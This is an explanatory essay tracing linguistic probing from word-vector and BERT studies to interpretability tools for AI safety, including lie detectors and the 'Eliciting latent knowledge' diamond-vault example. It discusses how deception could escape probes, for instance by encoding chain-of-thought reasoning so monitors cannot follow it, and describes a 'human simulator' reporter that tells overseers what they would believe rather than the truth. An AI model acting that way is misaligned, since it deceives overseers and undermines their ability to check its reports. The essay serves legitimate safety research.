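# How linguistic probing became a premise of interpretability as a safety tool

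## What a probe is and what it has been taken to show

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds about its input. A researcher records the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer, then trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers alone. Around 2015, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began to use probes to look for grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, tense, and whether a subject is singular or plural. AI safety researchers later hoped to use similar methods to find out what a model believes, whether it is lying, and what hidden goals it has. Their work is part of interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do.

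Seven assumptions connect a good score on a grammar test to a claim about a model's beliefs. Explaining them first requires some technical background.

### Next-word prediction, layers and activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain the process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, which then passes through a series of processing steps called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers for "Orleans" come to reflect the "New" before it. A small network then transforms each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's list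 from the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token, or for one whole input such as an image. In a real language model, an activation has thousands of entries, and it helps to picture the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

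Nobody decides in advance what a language model's activations will represent. In pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, a program feeds the model the opening of a passage, compares its prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make that token more probable next time. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on people's ratings of its answers. Pre-training supplies no labels that mark words as nouns or sentences as false. If the activations still distinguish nouns from verbs, that distinction arose as a by-product of prediction, and researchers have to look for it.

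### The probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network at once. Like a thermometer, a probe must not change what it measures, so training adjusts the probe's parameters and leaves the network's fixed.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the general form of a probe. A network f maps an input x to an output and computes an activation f_l(x) at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a predicted property z. The two tasks can be quite different. For example, f might classify a text as favourable or hostile, while g predicts each word's part of speech. Because g takes its input from f, its score depends on the network and the network's training data, as well as on the probe and the probe's labelled examples.

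The most common kind is the linear probe. For a property with two values, such as noun or verb, it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the word is a noun. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 for the labelled nouns and close to 0 for the labelled verbs.

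Suppose activations had only two numbers, and that training ended at w = (2, −2) and b = 0. With invented activations for a few words, the probe gives:

| Word | Activation h | w·h + b | p (noun) |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| table | (4, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |
| eat | (1, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| carry | (3, 4) | −2 | 0.12 |
| walk, in "a long walk" | (3, 2.5) | 1 | 0.73 |
| walk, in "they walk home" | (2.5, 3) | −1 | 0.27 |

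The difference between the two numbers, which w picks out, separates the nouns from the verbs. Neither number is enough alone. For example, the first number is 2 and 4 for the unambiguous nouns and 1 and 3 for the unambiguous verbs. We can draw w as an arrow pointing from the verbs towards the nouns, which researchers call a direction in activation space. They call a property decodable if a probe can predict it from activations better than chance. The two rows for "walk" have different activations because attention has mixed in information from the neighbouring words, so a probe can in principle do more than look up each word's class in a dictionary.

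With more than two classes, the softmax function replaces σ and gives one probability per class. Some researchers use probes with their own hidden layers, which can separate classes with curved boundaries instead of the straight ones a linear probe is limited to.

A probe's score measures how easily the probe can extract some information from a layer, not how much of it the layer contains. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can hold more information about the input than the layer before it, because each layer computes its output from the previous one. Yet when they attached linear probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell almost without interruption, from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 after the last block of layers, because the later layers arranged the information in a form that a linear probe could use more easily.

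Probes can be scored by accuracy, but safety researchers often prefer the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a probe gives three nouns the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two verbs 0.6 and 0.1, the noun scores higher in five of the six noun-verb pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. The measure needs no cut-off between "noun" and "verb", which makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a lie detector would raise in use. A detector with a high AUROC may catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest statements. If one statement in a thousand is a lie, that detector raises about fifty false alarms for each lie told.

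Probes need labels, so they can detect only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

### Seven assumptions between a score and a belief

Researchers have inferred a lot from probe scores. Belinkov reviewed the early grammar studies and found that researchers took a high score to show the quality of a network's representations, or how readable or extractable the information in them was, often without defining these terms. They took a low score to show that the property was missing. Some also treated a high score as evidence of how the network does its job. Safety researchers added the idea of latent knowledge, which is information that a model has and uses but does not report. Getting from the noun-and-verb table to a reading of latent knowledge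 requires the following assumptions.

1. Training to predict creates structured knowledge. A network that must choose between "is" and "are" after "The dogs behind the fence" does better if it keeps track of the plural subject, and the assumption is that training builds such a record. Herrmann and Levinstein make the parallel case for truth. Sceptics object that a language model only predicts sequences; they reply that this confuses the goal of a system with the means by which it reaches the goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in some domains anyway. A decodable property does not by itself point to training, however. When Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training, its random layers already brought the probe's error down from 8% to 2%.

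2. The score reflects the network, not the probe. A probe with many parameters might simply memorise that "river" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, in which case it needs nothing from the activation except the identity of the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, state the problem in general form: if an activation preserves the input without loss, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. They proposed control tasks, which have arbitrary labels and so measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The practice survives. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports each probe's AUROC minus that of a control probe trained on altered labels. With labels shuffled among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, the difference was positive for all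 50 probes at the layers under study, and averaged 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

3. The network uses what the probe reads. After the word "People", a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If a researcher edits the activation so that it registers as singular, and the model uses that information, the preference should flip, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out. If nothing changes, the plural may be a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer picks up. Belinkov remarks that early work largely took this assumption for granted. How much it matters depends on the purpose. Barez and colleagues note that an alarm only has to detect that some information is present, whereas an explanation of the model's behaviour has to show that the information does some work.

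4. The property has a simple form, usually a direction. Grammatical number would then vary along one arrow in activation space, whatever the sentence, and w·h would measure it. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong version every concept has a direction of this kind, and in its weak version only some do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe what the alternative might look like. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play a discovered attack, in which one piece steps aside to unmask another. An opponent can learn to expect the pattern. But the program need not contain anything that stands for "discovered attack", because each instance can come out of the search independently. Deception in a language model could conceivably have the same character, and then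 there would be no single thing for a probe to find.

5. A probe fitted where people can supply labels works where they cannot. Anyone can label "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false. A lie detector earns its keep on a model's account of its own plans, which nobody can check. Herrmann and Levinstein list claims that cannot go into a test set because people do not agree on them, such as "humans have free will" or "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", and add that one would very much like to know what models make of such questions. The gap can also be much narrower than that. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites evidence that linear probes often fail when the wording merely goes from affirmative to negative, as from "The sky is green" to "The sky is not blue". For deliberate deception, even the labels on the near side of the gap are in doubt. Smith and colleagues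 ask whether a model that has instructions to play a liar is deceiving anyone, or just following the script.

6. What the probe reads is the model's own belief, not what people would say. Suppose a model repeats a popular error while its internal computation favours the correct answer. A detector of lies ought to react. A probe that had learned to recognise popular opinion would pass the statement as honest. The two kinds of probe are hard to tell apart in advance, because test sets consist of settled facts, and on settled facts "true" and "believed by most Westerners" (Herrmann and Levinstein's example) receive the same labels.

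The assumption also requires some account of what a model's belief would be. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal mark that tags a sentence as true or false and that the model then uses to produce its text. For Smith and colleagues, a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to the belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a "default belief" as what the model consistently says in its ordinary role of helpful assistant, with no incentive to lie. The study checks consistency by sampling five answers per question, and it counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts the default belief when the model plays another character. It also discards every question that the assistant answers wrongly. This makes the labels cleaner, but default belief and truth then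 coincide on all the remaining questions, so the test cannot distinguish which of the two a successful probe has found.

7. The reading stays valid as models grow more capable and are trained further. The weights w and b fit the activations of one network at one moment. Further training changes the parameters that produce those activations, while the probe stays as it was, and a successor model has different activations altogether. A detector that catches today's model in a lie would have to catch a later one that lies by another route. According to Smith and colleagues, the most sophisticated known cases of deception by language models still depend on a written chain of thought, the text that a model produces while it works towards an answer. They describe three ways in which this could change. Models may come to do more of their reasoning in a single pass through the layers, they may write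 it down in a code that a monitor cannot follow, or developers may build models that do not reason in words at all. Herrmann and Levinstein leave the matter open for belief. They hesitate to require that a model's beliefs stay stable while training alters its weights, since most users only ever meet a model whose weights are frozen.

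## Decoding studies that read grammar out of trained networks

### Fixed word vectors

Researchers applied the first probes to word vectors rather than to the inside of a language model. Each word in the vocabulary has one vector, which is a list of numbers. A program learns the vectors from raw text by adjusting the numbers until a word's vector helps to predict the words around it. A word has the same vector wherever it occurs, so a probe cannot tell the noun "walk" in "a long walk" from the verb "walk" in "they walk home".

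By 2015, word vectors had improved parsers, the programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure, which suggested that the vectors contained some grammatical information. To find out what information, Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers to predict seven properties of a word from its vector alone: its part of speech, gender, case, number and tense, the part of speech of the word it depends on, and the type of that dependency. The tests covered seven languages, including Basque, Hungarian and Polish, and six kinds of vector.

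Köhn compared the probes' accuracy with a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one was the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The upper one was the accuracy of giving each word its own most common class, because a fixed vector can't show whether "put" is in the past or present tense in a given sentence. The better vectors came close to the upper reference point on every property. With 200 numbers per vector, four of the methods averaged between 80% and 83% across the tasks, while a fifth, GloVe, averaged near 70%. Accuracy was especially high for part of speech, at 94.4% for one popular kind of vector.

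Köhn also drew a geometric conclusion. The classifier computes a linear score f for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Take two vectors x and y that it labels as nouns. Any point between them has the form z = (1 − λ)x + λy, with λ between 0 and 1, and because the scores are linear,

f_noun(z) = (1 − λ) f_noun(x) + λ f_noun(y)

If the noun score is higher than every other class's score at two points, it is also higher at any point between them, because each score there is the same weighted average of its values at the two points. The points the classifier labels as nouns therefore form a single region without holes. Any linear classifier divides the space this way, whatever the data, so the evidence comes from its accuracy. If the classifier is nearly always right, nearly all the real nouns must lie inside that region. High accuracy therefore gave some support, at least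 for word classes, to the assumption that a property has a simple form.

Probes already targeted more than grammar in 2015. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) used logistic regression, the σ(w·h + b) of the previous section, to predict facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities from their word vectors. The vectors were trained on 100 billion words of news, and the facts came from Freebase, a public database. None of the test countries appeared in the probe's training data. On yes-or-no facts, such as World Bank membership, the probe's accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.86 for always giving the more common answer and 0.96 for a probe given the Freebase entries themselves. The gain over the 0.86 baseline looks small because most of the answers are "no". On the F-score, which gives no credit for a correct "no", the probe scored 0.51 and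 the baseline 0.13.

The probe ranked countries well by latitude, income per head and fertility rate, which affect how people write about a country. It did badly on the numeric codes that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives to countries in roughly alphabetical order. Yet it did well on international calling codes, which also look arbitrary. Gupta and colleagues traced this to geography, since codes that start with 2 belong to Africa and codes that start with 4 to western and northern Europe. A probe can therefore predict a calling code from a vector that contains only a rough location. A good score shows that the vector contains something that varies with the label, but identifying it takes further work.

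### Sentence vectors and translation networks

Researchers next turned to networks that process whole sentences. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of turning a sentence into one vector. The first averages the vectors of the sentence's words. The second uses two networks. An encoder reads the sentence word by word and produces a vector, and a decoder is trained to reproduce the sentence from that vector. After training, the researchers discarded the decoder and probed the encoder's vectors.

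They tested three basic properties with a probe that had one hidden layer, using 150,000 Wikipedia sentences for training and 25,000 for testing. For sentence length, the probe chose among eight ranges. Always guessing the most common range was 20% accurate, while the probe reached 45% to 65% on averaged vectors, depending on their size, and 82% to 87% on vectors from the encoder with enough dimensions. For word order, the probe received the sentence vector and two of the sentence's words and predicted which came first, so guessing gave 50%. Accuracy was 91% with the best encoder and 70% with averaged vectors, which is surprising because an average doesn't depend on the order of the words.

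Adi and colleagues traced the 70% to regularities in English word order. Some words usually come before others, so the probe lost only about three percentage points when it was given the two words without the sentence vector. When they shuffled the words of each sentence, accuracy fell to chance. The encoder's vectors still gave good results on shuffled sentences, so they recorded word order.

The probe could recover sentence length for a different reason. The numbers in word vectors scatter around zero, so averaging more of them brings the result closer to zero. A long sentence therefore has a short average vector, which the probe can measure. Replacing every word with a random one hardly affected the probe's score. The vector does carry information about sentence length, but only as a side effect of averaging.

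Adi and colleagues stated their method's premise cautiously and only for failed probes: if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode it, at least not in a useful way. Other groups also drew conclusions from successful probes. Conneau and colleagues (2018) compiled ten probing tasks for sentence encoders, including predicting the depth of the parse tree, the tense of the main verb and whether the subject is singular or plural. In a passage Belinkov quotes, they take a successful tense probe to mean that the encoder "is storing readable tense information" in its vectors.

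Translation networks offered a harder test of what training contributes. Unlike older translation systems, they had no explicit grammatical components. For *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Shi, Padhi and Knight trained one network to translate English into French and another to copy English sentences. They then trained a logistic regression probe to predict from the encoder's vector whether a sentence was active or passive. Always answering "active" was right about 83% of the time. The probe was about 93% accurate on the translation network but no better than that baseline on the copying network. The copying network must have preserved the difference in some form, since its decoder could reproduce the sentences, but the probe could not extract it. The training task can thus determine whether a network encodes a grammatical property in a form that a simple probe can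 use.

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, extended the comparison to separate layers. They froze trained translation networks and then trained classifiers to predict parts of speech and finer details of word form. Networks that built words from characters did much better than networks with one vector per word, especially on rare words. The lower layers of the encoder were better at word structure, although adding layers improved the translations. Belinkov and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that the higher layers concentrate on meaning. *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018) tested this by comparing part-of-speech tags with semantic tags, which can separate words that share a part of speech but differ in meaning, such as "every" and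 "no". Lower layers tended to be better for parts of speech and higher layers for semantics.

Other conclusions from this work changed. In 2017 the group reported that translating into languages with simpler word forms gave better representations of the source words. In 2018 it found that the target language had little effect, especially in the better translation systems. The first published version of the 2017 paper concluded that the decoder learns very little about word structure, but the corrected version found that encoder and decoder representations were similar in quality.

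In the same period, Alain and Bengio used layer-by-layer probes to look for something easier to detect than grammar. They measured how well each layer of an image classifier predicted the categories that the classifier was learning. Training directly pushes the last layer to separate those categories, but nothing in the training objective requires the intermediate layers to be good inputs for a linear classifier, so the steady improvement from layer to layer surprised them. They added that the same probes could be fitted to any other set of labels. The grammar studies did this with labels that the original training had not directly rewarded.

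### The sentiment neuron

Researchers had already examined individual units in recurrent language models, which read text one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers as they go. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation. Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found one that tracked sentiment, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*.

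A network built at OpenAI learned to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, which were not labelled as positive or negative. The researchers then trained a logistic regression on the values of the network's 4,096 units to classify sentences from film reviews, with a penalty for using many units. It reached about 92% accuracy, slightly above the best earlier system on that test, and relied mostly on a single unit. On a separate set of longer film reviews, a simple cut-off on that unit was also about 92% accurate, less than one percentage point below the result from using all 4,096.

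The researchers then had the network generate text while they held the unit at a fixed value. It wrote enthusiastic reviews when the value was high and complaints when it was low. Few studies that probed for grammar at the time offered similar evidence that the network used what the probe had found.

The result made it plausible that a network trained only to predict text would develop a compact internal variable for something as abstract as the writer's attitude, and that researchers could find it with a few labels. Finding such a variable is much closer to reading a belief than probing for parts of speech is. But the setting was favourable, because the network read only reviews, and few things help more in predicting the rest of a review than knowing whether the customer liked the product. It was also unusual for a single unit to represent a concept. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe,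 2024), a history of interpretability research in NLP, describes the standard objection to single-unit findings, which is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity has no single meaning. A probe that reads a direction across many units avoids part of this problem.

### Layers in ELMo and BERT

In 2018, language models became the usual starting point for NLP systems. Developers trained a large model to predict text and then fed its activations to smaller programs for particular tasks. Probing grew along with the models, and the BlackBoxNLP workshop, first held in 2018 for such work, quickly became one of the most popular in the field, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe.

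ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, consisted of two recurrent language models, one that predicted the next word and one that predicted the previous word. Each had two layers above a layer that represented words without context. In *Deep Contextualized Word Representations*, Peters and colleagues (2018) probed the two upper layers. A linear classifier identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy from the first layer and 96.8% from the second. To tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, they averaged the activations for each sense in labelled texts and gave each new word the sense with the nearest average. This scored 67.4 on the first layer and 69.0 on the second, compared with 65.9 for always choosing the most common sense. Grammar was thus slightly easier to read from the first layer and word meaning slightly easier to read from the second, the same order that Belinkov and colleagues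 had seen in translation networks.

*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, a second study by Peters and colleagues in the same year, found a similar order in three network designs. Word form was easiest to read from the bottom layers, local grammar from the layers above them, and the links between pronouns and what they refer to from layers near the top. This suggested that the pattern came from learning from text rather than from one particular architecture.

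Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, ran linear probes on ELMo, on an early OpenAI model and on BERT, across more than a dozen tasks. BERT is a Google language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. On parts of speech, probes on ELMo and BERT reached about 97%, probes on fixed GloVe vectors about 90%, and the best purpose-built systems about 98%. On finding and classifying names, the contextual models scored about 83 to 84, GloVe about 53 and the best purpose-built systems about 91. Linear probes therefore recovered nearly everything needed for parts of speech but missed much of what was needed for names. The first layer worked best for the most tasks in ELMo, while the middle layers did in BERT and the OpenAI model.

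The best-known claim about layers comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). Before neural networks, a typical language system labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom, and finally decided which expressions referred to the same person or thing. Tenney and colleagues looked for the same sequence in the 24 layers of BERT's larger version. They used small classifiers that predicted a label from the activations for a word or phrase, or for a pair of them.

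They measured depth in two ways. In the first, each probe received a weighted mixture of all layers and learned the weights s_ℓ, which add up to 1. The centre of gravity, Σ ℓ·s_ℓ, is then the average layer from which the probe drew. In the second, they trained a series of probes, the first with access to the bottom layer only and each later one with access to one more layer. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement that comes from adding layer ℓ, the expected layer is

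Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

Suppose a probe scores 80 with only the bottom layer (layer 0), 90 when layer 1 is added, and 94 when layer 2 is added, with no gain from later layers. Its expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4) / 14, or about 1.3.

By this measure, the properties came in roughly the classical order. The expected layer was about 3.4 for parts of speech, 5.7 for grammatical dependencies, 6.5 for semantic roles (who did what to whom), and 9.5 for coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was less clear by centre of gravity, which was about 11.7 for parts of speech, 13.8 for dependencies, 13.6 for semantic roles, and 15.8 for coreference. Dependencies and semantic roles were almost level, and their order was reversed.

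Both numbers are averages over thousands of examples. They describe where probes find useful information, but do not show that BERT computes one stage from the result of another. Tenney and colleagues gave examples that ran against the usual order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" a place, and changed the label to organisation (the team) only after higher layers had resolved its role in the sentence. Another, less linguistic explanation for the average order is that the layers could differ mainly in how far information has moved along the sentence, since a word's part of speech usually depends on its neighbours, while a pronoun may refer to something several clauses back.

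Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this study and a similar one and found the evidence for separate stages inconclusive. They built a probe that accounted for a word's position in the sentence as well as the layer, and compared results across different random starting points and different moments in the probe's training. They found regularities stronger than the order of the layers. They objected to treating depth as the main explanation of how linguistic structure is organised in BERT's activations, not to the claim that the structure is there. Lower layers may still be better on average for some purposes, but a researcher monitoring a model cannot deduce from the pipeline account which layer will hold a given property.

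### The structural probe

The studies so far assigned labels to words or sentences. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether activations contain an entire parse tree. In the kind of tree they used, each word except one attaches to another word, its head. In "Dogs near Paris bark", "dogs" attaches to "bark" as its subject, "near" attaches to "dogs", and "Paris" attaches to "near". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. "Paris" and "bark" are next to each other in the sentence but three links apart in the tree.

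The probe looks for a way to measure the same distances in activation space. It consists of a single matrix B, a table of weights that turns each activation h into a new and usually shorter list of numbers. The predicted distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

In words, subtract one activation from the other, multiply the difference by B, square each resulting number and add up the squares. Imagine a B that sends "dogs" to the point (0, 0, 0), "near" to (0, 1, 0), "Paris" to (0, 1, 1) and "bark" to (1, 0, 0). These invented positions give:

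| Pair | Difference after B | Sum of squares | Links in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, near | (0, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| dogs, Paris | (0, −1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| dogs, bark | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| near, Paris | (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| near, bark | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Paris, bark | (−1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

Each link in the tree has length 1 and its own direction, at right angles to the others. The squared distance between two words therefore equals the number of links between them, which is why the formula uses it. "Paris" and "bark" are three links apart, so their squared distance is 3 and their ordinary distance is √3.

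Training starts from sentences with trees drawn by linguists. For every pair of words in a sentence, the program takes the absolute difference between the tree distance and d(i, j). It adds up these errors and divides the total by the square of the sentence length so that long sentences do not dominate. It then adjusts B, which is the same for all sentences, to reduce the result.

For a new sentence, the program computes d for every pair of words and keeps the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. In the example, it would keep the three pairs at distance 1, which are the links of the tree. The score is the share of the linguists' links that the program recovers, ignoring direction. A second probe uses ‖Bh_i‖² to predict how far each word is below the top of the tree, which identifies the main verb.

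Connecting each word to its neighbour recovers about 49% of the links in English newspaper text. In the example, this would get two of the three links right but wrongly join "Paris" to "bark". The structural probe recovered about 77% from ELMo's first upper layer and about 82% from the best layer of the larger BERT. It recovered only about 27% from ELMo's bottom layer, which represents words without context, so it could not work out the trees from the identity of the words alone. But it recovered about 60% from a control network with random, untrained weights in the layer above the words, so 60% is a fairer baseline than zero.

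Multiplication by a matrix can stretch, rotate and discard dimensions, but it cannot carry out a procedure such as parsing, so the result is stronger evidence about the network than a similar score from a large probe would be. The result also broadened the idea of a simple form from one direction for one property to a subspace whose distances match a whole structure. The trees still came from outside the network. Some grammarians would attach "Paris" directly to "dogs" and treat "near" as a marker on "Paris", and a probe trained on their trees would be fitted to different distances. The experiment shows that a simple transformation maps activations onto one annotation scheme fairly well, but the network may organise grammar in some other, related way.

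### Why prediction might produce grammar

The usual explanation for these findings is the first of the seven assumptions, that training to predict words rewards a network for keeping track of grammatical structure, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. Adi and colleagues make a similar argument about sentence encoders, that the encoder's vector must contain a good deal of information about the sentence because the decoder needs it.

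The probing studies showed only that finished networks contain decodable grammar, and most did not vary the training task to find out where it came from. The contrast Shi, Padhi and Knight found between networks trained to translate and networks trained to copy is some of the best evidence that the task matters. Adi and colleagues made a related comparison between an encoder trained to reproduce its own input and skip-thought, an encoder trained to predict the sentences before and after the one it reads. When the words in each sentence were shuffled, the accuracy of predicting sentence length from skip-thought's encodings fell from 82% to 68%, while accuracy for the other encoder barely changed. Predicting neighbouring sentences seems to have made skip-thought more dependent on normal English word order, although the two encoders also differed in size and training text.

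Even when a task requires some knowledge, the network may store it outside the part being probed. When Adi and colleagues enlarged their encoder from 750 to 1,000 dimensions, the probe got worse at telling which words a sentence contained, but the decoder got better at reproducing sentences. They suspected that the larger decoder had learned enough about English to reproduce sentences from a less informative vector. On shuffled sentences, the reproduction score fell from 32.5 to 8.2 while the probes on the encoder stayed largely accurate. Most of what this system had learned about English was therefore apparently in the decoder, which the researchers discarded.

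A model can also predict well without learning the structure a linguist has in mind. In most English sentences the subject is the noun closest to the verb, so a model that follows the nearest noun will usually choose the right verb form. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested recurrent networks on sentences where the nearest noun differs in number from the subject. A network trained only to predict words made far more errors on these sentences than one trained with explicit labels for the verb's number, and the paper concluded that word prediction alone was not enough. *Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically* (Gulordava and colleagues, 2018) reported much better results from carefully tuned language models, even on grammatical sentences that made no sense. Prediction can lead a network to track the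 subject, but whether it does depends on the model and how well it was trained.

Whether a probe can recover a fact also depends on how much that fact affects the text. Verb agreement comes up in sentence after sentence, so training constantly penalizes a model that gets it wrong. The ISO country codes in the study by Gupta and colleagues are definite facts too, but they hardly affect how anyone writes about a country, and a probe on the country's word vector predicted them worse than a constant guess did.

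## What safety documents took from probing

The texts in which safety researchers set out their plans only partly support the idea that NLP researchers developed probing on grammar and safety researchers later applied it to beliefs. The best-known early text mentions no probing studies. Another relies on findings about syntax and sentiment but does not discuss the doubts NLP researchers had already raised about probes.

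### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that it relies on but its users cannot see. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, published the work, which became known as the ELK report.

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. The vault has a camera, and an AI system operates it because there are too many sensors and moving parts for anyone to operate by hand. One network, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and produces the video the camera would record next. A second network, trained on people's judgements, rates how good the predicted video looks. A search program tests many sequences of actions on these networks and carries out the one with the best rating.

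Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect and get a top rating, but the predictor could hardly get the video right without accounting for the picture somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor "knows" about the tampering in that sense, and they want to be able to ask it whether the diamond is still there. More cameras might help for a while, but they don't want safety to depend on staying ahead of a system whose search may find ways to fool cameras.

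Their first proposal is to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. In the formal version, z is a list of numbers that represents what happened in the vault, q is a question in ordinary language, and the reporter computes

answer = r(q, z; θ)

Here θ stands for the reporter's parameters, which training adjusts until people judge the answers good. Apart from taking a question as input, the reporter has the general form of a probe, and one that answered a single yes-or-no question with a weighted sum would be a linear probe. Christiano and colleagues do not limit the reporter to this form, and they worry most about cases where an honest reporter would have to be more complex than the predictor.

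### The direct translator and the human simulator

People can label only the cases they understand, so the reporter has to learn from simple break-ins and then answer questions about complicated ones. To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it, and with probabilities for each variable given the ones it depends on. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is what occupies that point. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

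An honest reporter, which they call the direct translator, would look through the predictor's points, find the diamond, and set the person's variable to match. A dishonest one, the human simulator, would take only the actions and the videos from the predictor. It would work out what a person would conclude from them and give that as its answer. The two reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" as follows:

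| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves an undetectable picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

Reliable labels exist only for cases like the first two rows, where both reporters are right, so training does not favour the translator. Any mistake in the labels would favour the simulator, which reproduces people's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues discuss what it would take to label a billion examples without an error and think it might be feasible, but both reporters would match even perfect labels equally well.

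Better-informed labellers do not solve this problem either. Someone who secretly operates the vault can label tricks that an onlooker would miss, and AI assistants could explain even more. But training might then produce a simulator of a better-informed person, which would fail on the first trick that person could not understand.

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalties on the reporter itself. Under their worst-case standard, a method fails if they can describe one plausible network that defeats it. A penalty on complexity seems to favour the translator, since a simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning while a translator only has to locate the diamond. Some NLP researchers kept their probes simple for a related reason. But the translator loses this advantage if the predictor represents the world in terms very different from human ones. It might have to get from fields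 to atoms, then to molecules, then to people before it could report how many people are in a room. Each step makes the translator more complicated, while the human reasoning that a simulator has to copy stays the same.

Another proposal comes close to layer-by-layer probing. Researchers would attach a reporter at every layer and prefer those that branch off early. The predictor presumably computes that the thief takes the diamond before it computes everything the camera will show, so an early reporter could have access to the theft but not to the finished video. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. If early answers are preferred, a reporter could learn to answer at that point that the diamond is safe.

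Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about comparing a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose an innocent-looking action X often helps to corrupt the camera. After X, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. People who do not understand X would put both chances at 1%. When a simulator finds a safe-looking diamond in a video, it assigns the two explanations equal probability, as a person would, so it reports each in about 25% of cases. It reports both together in only 0.5% of cases, although two independent events with those chances would coincide in about 6%. A translator would report 49% and 1%, without this unusually low overlap. People could therefore catch a simulator without knowing what happened in any single case. A more sophisticated simulator might learn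 to fake a translator's pattern of answers, and Christiano and colleagues left open whether that would take more computation than honest translation. Christiano gave the worst-case problem perhaps a 50% chance of having a solution.

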